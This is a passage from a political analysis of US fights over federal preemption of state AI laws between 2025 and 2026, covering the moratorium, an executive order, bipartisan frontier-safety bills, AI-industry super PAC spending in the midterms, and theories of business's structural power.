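The House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote in May 2025. One clause in the bill, which was about a thousand pages long, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said in June that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. Until then, the moratorium had advanced as Culpepper would expect.

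Senate rules then forced Republicans to change the moratorium. They were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority, but only if each provision has more than an incidental effect on federal spending or revenue. A ban on state laws alone would not meet that test, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to $500 million in new money for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), through which the federal government pays states to extend internet service. A state that wanted the new money would have had to suspend its AI rules.

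Attorneys general from both parties and a group of Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned the compromise and forced a vote on removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

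The 99 votes to remove the moratorium exaggerate the opposition to it. Cruz voted for removal, probably because the moratorium was going to fail anyway and a vote to keep it would only have given opponents something to quote. The 99 senators included people who wanted strict AI rules, people who wanted states to keep their powers, and at least one who still wanted preemption.

Republicans tried again that autumn with the defense bill, which Congress passes every year because the military depends on it. On November 19, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language. Within weeks, House leaders gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill. The bill Congress passed in December dealt with how the military and intelligence agencies test and use AI, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) in *December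 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Preemption had failed a second time, but without a recorded vote that would show who opposed it.

### Preemption by executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Since Congress had given him no power to displace state AI laws, the order relied on lawsuits, money and federal agencies to pressure states.

Trump's order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after states have paid for building networks. Lau and colleagues add that the order told other agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants. Trump had acted alone to create a link between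 broadband money and state AI laws similar to one the Senate had rejected five months earlier. The legal basis for this link is weak because Congress normally sets the conditions states must meet to receive federal money.

The administration has carried out the order unevenly.

| Part of the order | What followed |
|---|---|
| Lawsuits | The Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, as did xAI. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled. |
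| Broadband money | In June 2026 it was still legally uncertain whether the condition would hold. |
| Federal Trade Commission | On July 1, 2026, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal law already displaces laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. |
| Federal Communications Commission | Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to its efforts to preempt state laws. |
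| Proposal for Congress | On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". |

None of this has struck down a state law, but it has made state laws more expensive to defend. Colorado may have rewritten its act partly for that reason, though Governor Jared Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it once. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. The original act dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, so the rewrite is weak evidence about rules for frontier developers.

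Utah provides better evidence. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wrote a bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader on February 12, 2026, that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill". The bill then died in the Senate. The letter may not have been the only cause, but the bill had met little visible resistance before then.

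Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. His opposition to the White House on AI evidently didn't turn most Republican voters against him.

Similar pressure failed elsewhere. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after Trump issued his order, and Illinois passed its audit requirement the following year. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. All three governors are Democrats and have little to gain from pleasing Trump. A White House letter probably has the most influence on legislators in the president's party.

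### Bills that preempt and regulate

By May 2026, big technology companies were stepping up their lobbying of Congress for a national standard, according to policy analysts cited in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts joined him. Bullock reports that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her.

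The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on June 4, would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and hire federally licensed auditors every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, while Illinois's maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million.

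The draft's timetable was less favorable to restraint. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would give developers up to a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor, but its section suspending state laws contained no such delay. All these provisions would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. A developer could therefore go almost a year with no state or federal duty to publish a framework, then face four or five audits before the requirement lapsed.

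Bullock, who works on AI safety law, still thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI. But he noted that a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to do anything about the problems the auditor found.

He also expected courts to read "specifically regulating" broadly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from regulating. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots for children could be struck down if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. Trahan's office gave a shorter list of affected laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The list included a California law on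 disclosing training data, part of another on watermarks, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The office described the safety laws as "federalized", although the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the draft, while the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge objected to its preemption clause (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, also objected to the clause. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft as a basis for negotiations. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze.

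The sponsors then split up the draft and put its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The new bill preempts much less state law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states could not impose new duties on developers for incident reporting, independent audits and verification, or transparency about catastrophic risk. They could still regulate the companies that deploy or use AI, protect minors, and apply their general laws.

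The July bill would also give the federal government new powers over developers:

- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would undergo an annual compliance audit.
- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would face continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time.
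- The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and violations could cost $10 million a day.

The last power is the strongest degree of state restraint, and no state has it. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to make written findings and, if the developer asked, defend them at a hearing. That might prevent another improvised order like the one Anthropic received in June, although officials could argue that an export control rests on different grounds.

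Trahan began to rework the bill in November. In a new summary published on the 19th, she proposes "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Politico reporting summarized by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

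The House did not vote on the FRONTIER Act in its main 2026 session. By September, the House Science Committee had approved the 11 other bills carved out of the draft, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the safety bill. At a panel on December 1, Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said he didn't expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident of it either (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

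### Why a vote for preemption isn't always a vote against restraint

A preemption bill removes some state rules and may add federal ones. Whether it weakens restraint depends on how the two compare.

| Proposal | State rules it would remove | Federal duties it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (House version, 2025) | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | None |
| Executive Order 14365 (2025) | None directly; it puts pressure on states with "onerous" laws | None |
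| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Laws on developing models, for three years | Frameworks, incident reports and six-monthly audits, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Frontier safety laws on transparency, audits and incident reports | Frameworks, incident reports, audits and a power to suspend models |
| FRONTIER Act (November 2026 plan) | Only laws weaker than the federal one | The July duties, with more on incident reports and on AI that helps build AI |

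The moratorium would clearly have reduced restraint. The July bill would increase it on paper, because it would replace three fairly mild laws with higher fines, closer inspection and the power to stop a model. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, had worried about the June draft. But in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, she called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date, citing its narrower preemption and its audits.

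Legislators can support preemption for opposite reasons. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, called frontier AI "a four-alarm fire" in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He wanted a bill that could pass soon, with stronger action later. A senator who helped defeat the moratorium may have cared about children's safety or states' rights and had no wish to hold up a frontier model. What legislators would put in place of the state laws is a better guide to where they stand on restraint. By that measure, the White House's record before June 2026 was poor, because it attacked state laws for months without proposing binding safety duties of comparable strength.

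### How well the theory fits

Culpepper's distinction between quiet and noisy politics explains much of this history. The moratorium passed the House when at least one member who voted for the bill didn't know it was included, and collapsed in the Senate after Blackburn forced a separate vote. The White House's clearest success against a frontier AI bill came through a letter to one legislative leader. Obernolte and Trahan, by contrast, published their draft and asked for comments, and the preemption clause was narrowed within seven weeks. The elections can't explain that first change because they were still more than three months away.

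Putting the override in long, must-pass bills concealed it less than supporters might have hoped. Reporters were writing about the defense bill's language while supporters were still circulating it.

The executive order is harder to fit into the theory. Trump signed it publicly, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was among the critics who argued that it couldn't block states. They couldn't stop the order because they had no way to force a vote on it. In this case, preemption benefited from the president's ability to act alone rather than from a lack of attention. But he still needed Congress or a court to displace a state law.

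It's also unclear how noisy the 2025 fight was. Culpepper's theory is about the attention of ordinary voters. Hendrix cites a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but people can hold that opinion without it affecting their vote. The best-organized opponents of the moratorium included governors, attorneys general and child safety groups. Olson's theory of small groups helps explain why the attorneys general organized, since there are only fifty of them at the state level and each stood to lose some power. The moratorium may have failed because it threatened another small group with a lot at stake, even if most voters never heard of it.

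### One national rulebook or fifty

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules raise costs and slow the country in its competition with China. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions. If state laws slow adoption less than Wagener assumes, the savings would be smaller.

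The number of state laws is also a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and Bullock describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical. A developer that writes one framework to the strictest standard has done most of the work of complying with all three. At the December panel, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave a better example of conflicting rules: some laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He warned that such conflicts hurt small businesses most. But this is a weak argument for the FRONTIER Act, which would leave online safety rules for minors in place and put its heaviest duties only on very large companies.

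A stronger case for federal rules is based on what states can't do well. Illinois will require audits, but developers will choose and pay the auditors, and the law doesn't explicitly give any state agency the power to write detailed standards for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke the licenses of those that failed to meet them. California's law has a similar weakness. Bullock says xAI complies with it by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms. But these are reasons to add a federal law, which Congress could do without removing the state ones.

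Opponents of preemption worry about losing the only binding US safety rules written specifically for frontier developers. If the Commerce Department enforced a new federal law weakly, state legislatures could no longer make up for it. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. The June draft and the July bill both reduce the danger of weak enforcement by letting state attorneys general enforce federal duties. But states couldn't add duties for risks that Congress had missed. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze for this reason, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

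A federal floor would protect the stronger state laws, but it would give companies much less of the uniformity they want. It could also be unclear which laws are stronger. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and doesn't require an audit. If a federal law allowed 15 days but required an annual audit, a court that compared the laws as a whole might find the federal one more protective and displace New York's, while a court that compared them clause by clause would keep the 72-hour deadline. Companies and safety groups would both have reason to fight over which comparison applies, and Trahan's final text will need to specify it.

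## AI super PACs and the campaign against Alex Bores

Besides lobbying legislators, AI companies and investors spent heavily to influence the 2026 elections. Their most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. If the electoral deterrence explanation is right, the campaign against him mattered mainly for its effect on legislators elsewhere.

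### Two camps with AI money

Leading the Future, the best-funded super PAC opposing strict AI rules, launched in August 2025. It started with more than $100 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together.

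The network spends on Democrats through Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission, while a nonprofit, Build American AI, can run "issue ads" without disclosing its donors (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). The same donors can therefore spend in both parties' primaries under names that won't put off either party's voters. Meta has its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, which aims partly to counter state AI regulation (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025).

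Public First, on the other side, wants stricter rules. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in late 2025. By September 2026 its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, Scripps News reported. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money can't go toward elections. But the nonprofit also funds a super PAC, and if it uses Anthropic's money to pay for other work, it can spend more of its remaining donors' money on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million.

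A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, joined in June 2026. It consists mostly of unions and tech workers, who object to billionaires on both sides.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future might not exist if Anthropic hadn't pushed for state AI laws. If he is right, much of this money comes from one part of the industry responding to another. This would fit poorly with the lobbying explanation, which works best when the firms want the same thing.

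### What the AI groups copied from crypto

Leading the Future took its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York. All three lost. According to *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), the lesson for other politicians is that Fairshake will advertise against them if they oppose crypto. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (quoted in White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

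The crypto industry's super PACs hardly mentioned crypto in their ads, and Fortune (2024) reported that they avoided the subject altogether in the battleground races of 2024. An ad can be about whatever is most likely to move voters, because politicians and their staff will still know who paid for it and why.

Leading the Future released its first two ads in December 2025. One praised Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House in Texas, as a "Trump conservative" and mentioned American technology investment and the race with China, but did not mention AI directly. The other attacked Bores. A later Think Big ad accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, while he worked at the data company Palantir, according to a City & State report reproduced by Longterm Wiki. His campaign called the claims "false and defamatory".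 Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is a donor to Leading the Future.

Fairshake also spends small sums on candidates who are almost certain to win. Molly White, who tracks crypto and AI election money, calls this a "back the winners" strategy in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). The strategy rewards friends and lets the group advertise a high success rate, which makes the threat against everyone else more believable.

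### Deterrence as a calculation

Take a legislator who is deciding whether to sponsor a bill on frontier models. Her expected cost is

cost = p × d × V

where p is the chance that a super PAC attacks her over the bill, d is how much an attack would lower her chance of re-election, and V is what the seat is worth to her. On the other side is B, the credit she expects for regulating, whether in votes, donations or the satisfaction of passing a good law. She sponsors the bill if B is greater than the cost.

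The numbers in this table are invented. With V at 100 and B at 1, the credit is worth one percent of a seat.

| Situation | Chance of an attack (p) | Fall in chance of re-election (d) | Expected cost | Does she sponsor the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No super PAC has attacked anyone yet | 5% | 10 points | 0.5 | Yes |
| She has just seen a colleague lose | 20% | 20 points | 4 | No |
| Same, but allies would match the attackers' money | 20% | 2 points | 0.4 | Yes |
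| The group can afford 12 attacks, and 20 legislators are sponsoring bills | 60% | 20 points | 12 | No |
| The group can afford 12 attacks, and 400 legislators are sponsoring bills | 3% | 20 points | 0.6 | Yes |

The only change between the first row and the second is that this legislator has watched a colleague lose. Nobody has attacked her, and her voters haven't changed their minds. She now thinks an attack is four times as likely and would do twice as much damage, so the expected damage is eight times as high. Suppose the campaign against her colleague cost $8 million and 200 legislators reacted as she did. The super PAC would have spent $40,000 per legislator, far less than it costs to defeat one.

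As the last two rows show, a group with $100 million can pay for only twelve campaigns at $8 million each, so legislators are much safer if many of them act together. But no legislator wants to go first, and a super PAC has a strong incentive to target whoever does.

Deterrence costs even less in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. A group that wants no federal AI law has to deter or win over only 41 senators.

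The size of B depends on whether voters care about AI. Piper argues that Fairshake succeeded because few people pay attention to crypto, and that AI is different because Americans are starting to care about it intensely. Kovacevich isn't convinced that AI is a top priority for voters. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. Piper and Kovacevich could both be right about a particular race, because millions of dollars in attack ads can make AI an issue in a district where it wasn't one before.

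### The New York primary

New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that the winner of the party's June 2026 primary was almost certain to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future targeted him (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

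Bores complained that the spending would discourage other state lawmakers and members of Congress from trying to rein in the industry, according to Fortune (2026). Public First's super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, then advertised for him. So did Dream NYC, which began with a very large donation from one Anthropic employee, and You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor Chris Larsen created. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) reported on the day of the vote that the three groups had spent $19.4 million, more than the Bores campaign itself and more than twice the $8.15 million that Think Big spent against him. By later counts, about $15 million of the support came from Public First.

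Bores said he hadn't planned to center his campaign on AI, but he became the country's best-known candidate on the subject. An Emerson College poll in May showed him roughly tied with another assemblyman, Micah Lasher.

Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, came third with 10 percent, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). The margin was about 5,000 votes, The Information reported.

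Bores's loss is weak evidence that the $8 million spent against him worked. AI groups spent far more for him than against him, so if their money decided the race, he should have won. Lasher also had many advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler and Governor Hochul endorsed him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. Israel was a major subject in the district, which has the country's largest Jewish constituency, and voters also told reporters they cared about affordability and standing up to Trump.

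The attacks may even have helped Bores. Fortune (2026) judged in early June that they seemed to have lifted his campaign. Calvin credited the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to explain without the backlash how a little-known assemblyman gained so much support in a field that included a Kennedy. If Leading the Future had ignored Bores, he would probably have faced less opposition but also received less help and won a smaller share of the vote.

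That doesn't prove the ads failed. In a race this close, negative advertising could have taken the last few points from Bores even if it also made him famous. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election, though the group didn't publicly celebrate.

Defeating Bores gained Leading the Future little on policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. On election night he told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. The AI groups had mostly ignored him, although he would probably vote much as Bores would have. Leading the Future evidently cared more about who led on AI regulation than about who voted for it, which fits a strategy of deterrence better than an attempt to win a seat.

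A legislator in another state might be encouraged that the attack on Bores turned him from an outsider into a contender. Or she might be discouraged that he lost even with $19.4 million behind him, and wonder whether anyone would spend that much on her. Kovacevich doubted that there would be another battle like this one.

### Who won in November

According to early counts reported by NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won, as did 10 of the 17 that Public First backed. Two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided.

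Those are success rates of 85 and 59 percent, but they mostly reflect which races the groups chose. If a super PAC's money had no effect, and it backed 40 candidates who each had a 98 percent chance of winning and 8 who each had an even chance, it would average about 43 winners, which is slightly better than Leading the Future's record.

White therefore separates the races by how close they were, counting a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning toward one party. In the twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election, the side that crypto and AI super PACs backed lost nine. But most of the money in those races came from crypto, including $64 million in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. The AI groups' own record in close or closely watched races is easier to see race by race, using figures from White, Stan,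 Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (American Mission and Building the Future) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Alliance for a Better Future) | Rogers lost |
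| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Alliance for a Better Future) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Alliance for a Better Future) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Alliance for a Better Future) | Marshall lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary (Public First) | Ricketts won |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (American Mission); over $1 million against him (Guardrails Alliance) | Flint lost |
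| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary (Leading the Future); $612,000 against her (Guardrails Alliance) | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary (Public First) | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Public First); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel in his primary (You Can Push Back) | Rutinel won |
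| Florida, 25th district | Over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz in his primary (Leading the Future) | Moskowitz won |
| California, 34th district | Over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres (Guardrails Alliance) | Gomez lost |

A Kansas ad from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

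The industry made its largest bet of the general election in South Carolina. Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, entered the race in the final weeks, as a safe Republican seat began to look vulnerable. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

Blaming AI money for Graham's defeat would be as careless as crediting it with Bores's. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters in 2026 were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* noted. Most of the losers in the table are Republicans. Public First also backed Republicans who lost, including Marques, whose district had been redrawn to favor the party. A Democratic wave explains these results at least as well as a backlash against AI donors does.

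Public First also helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's original AI Act. Legislators making the calculation described above now have examples of two sponsors who reached Congress and one who didn't.

### The retreat from close races

Sledge found in federal records that, by late October, only 5 percent of the two main networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Late spending for Graham probably raised the 5 percent share a little, but Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the whole general election, mostly on safe seats.

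According to UA.News, the group's explanation is that money has more effect in primaries, where candidates are less well known and are still working out their views on AI. This is reasonable up to a point, since the primary in a safe district effectively decides who wins the seat. But Fairshake, the group it copied, spent $40 million on one Senate race in 2024 and $64 million on another in 2026.

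Critics think the public drove Leading the Future out. Jeff Hauser, whose Revolving Door Project campaigns against corporate influence, said that candidates no longer want its support, according to newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική*. If an AI group's endorsement loses a candidate votes, the group can still attack candidates it opposes but can do little to help those it supports.

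Its donors were also becoming less dependable. Brockman had planned to give a second $25 million but backed out after heavy criticism from OpenAI employees, many of whom wanted stricter rules for their own industry. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he wouldn't give again. The same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, which gives those researchers leverage over political donations that voters lack.

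### Why the spending totals differ

Published figures for this spending vary by a factor of two or more, mostly because reporters counted on different dates and included different committees.

| Subject | Figures | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Bores | $11 million, $13 million, $15 million, $19.4 million | The first three count Public First's groups at different times; the last adds other super PACs, including Larsen's |
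| Support for Graham | $2 million, $4.1 million, $4.8 million | The lowest leaves out Building the Future; the middle one may predate the last filings |
| Leading the Future's fundraising | $125 million in 2025; $50.3 million in 2025; over $75 million by October 2026 | The first is the network's own total; the others appear to cover only its main committee |
| Leading the Future's spending | $24 million by June; $34 million by October; at least $54 million by November | The first two cover part of the cycle; the last probably includes staff and other overhead |
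| All AI super PACs | $79 million; $117 million | The first covers House and Senate races; the second adds the two networks' separately reported totals |

The main committee reported raising $50.3 million for 2025, and the group raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fox News. Subtracting the $54 million it spent from that total of just over $75 million leaves about $21 million, close to the balance of just over $20 million that Stan reports.

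The $117 million figure is less reliable. Public First supplied its own $63 million figure, which may include issue advertising by its nonprofit, and Leading the Future's total may include state races, such as more than $2 million for Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor. The better estimate of money that went directly into congressional races is $79 million. White's figures support this estimate, since she puts combined crypto and AI spending at $250 million and crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves $80 million for AI.

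### Has anyone been deterred?

Election results can't show whether a super PAC scares legislators, since it could do so even if it lost every race it entered, and might not even if it won them all. The direct evidence would be bills that legislators wanted to introduce but didn't.

It would be good evidence of deterrence if retiring legislators, for whom V is close to zero, kept sponsoring AI bills at the usual rate after December 2025 while similar colleagues seeking re-election stopped. A drop in new bills only in states where Leading the Future was active would also be good evidence, as would a staff member's account of why a bill died. No study seems to have made either comparison yet, and no legislator appears to have said publicly that she dropped a frontier AI bill because of a super PAC.

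There is evidence of intent. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said the group meant to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out" on AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Kovacevich, who is friendlier to the industry, also thinks these campaigns are partly signals to other politicians. They may be right about the purpose, but neither gives an example of a politician who was deterred.

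In the most suggestive case, Hochul weakened the RAISE Act in December 2025, the same month that Leading the Future began advertising against the bill's sponsor. She was up for re-election the next year. But company lobbying or White House pressure could also explain her changes.

Other legislators continued to pursue AI regulation. In Illinois, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on the March primaries and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*). The state enacted its audit requirement the same year. In Utah, Doug Fiefia campaigned against AI super PACs and won. Six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost. Jay Obernolte, one of its two lead sponsors, had Leading the Future's support in his primary that June, yet the bill goes well beyond the light regulation the group wants.

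Legislators who kept quiet leave no such record, but these examples rule out the strongest version of the explanation, which is that the threat silences nearly everyone.

Candidates the group supported did not always agree with it, either. After it spent more than $2 million on ads for Donalds, he endorsed state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue much more than "pro-AI spending".

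Leading the Future says it will spend again in the 2028 campaign. The money it has left would pay for two more campaigns like the one against Bores, at $8 million each, so the threat it poses now depends largely on whether its donors give again.

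## Data center investment and its weight in economic growth

Large technology companies expected to spend roughly $700 billion in 2026 on data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, according to Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year* (2026). Under the growth dependence explanation, officials protect this spending even when no company lobbies them.

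### Why governments might depend on investors

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave this idea its best-known form in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private firms decide how much to invest, where to build and how many people to hire. A government can't order them to do any of this, so it has to offer inducements such as low taxes or light regulation. If firms cut back, unemployment rises and voters blame the government. Officials therefore come to see the needs of business as part of their own job. Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business. Social Science Works sees an example in the relationship between Elon Musk and the Social Democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a factory.

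The sociologist Fred Block reached a similar conclusion from Marxist premises in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977). He argued that capitalists mostly look after their own firms and don't run the state. But politicians and senior officials need tax revenue and public support, and both depend on the economy, so they avoid damaging business confidence. Block expected this constraint to loosen in wars and depressions, when governments direct more of the economy themselves or when confidence has already collapsed.

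Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested the theory with a formal model and concluded that "in a static sense the theory is false." In their model, a government with the right taxes can redistribute income almost as it likes and firms will still invest.

Suppose an owner has $100 of profit, which she can spend now or invest at 10 percent. The government taxes profit at 40 percent, but only when she takes it out to spend. After tax, she can have $60 now, or invest the full $100 and have $66 next year. Waiting still earns her 10 percent, so the tax gives her no reason to invest less.

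If an investor knows a tax will begin next year, she can have $100 now or $66 later, so she stops investing. An expected policy can therefore reduce investment even if it would be harmless once in force. For AI, this suggests that a legislature might deter investors more by debating a licensing bill for two years than by quickly passing a clear one.

Critics of the theory point out that business often loses. In 1970 Congress passed strict limits on car emissions over the industry's objections and created a federal agency for workplace safety. The political scientist David Vogel used this period to argue that business power rises and falls, and tends to be weaker when the economy is doing well because voters take growth for granted. If he is right, a boom in AI investment could make it easier for governments to restrain AI developers.

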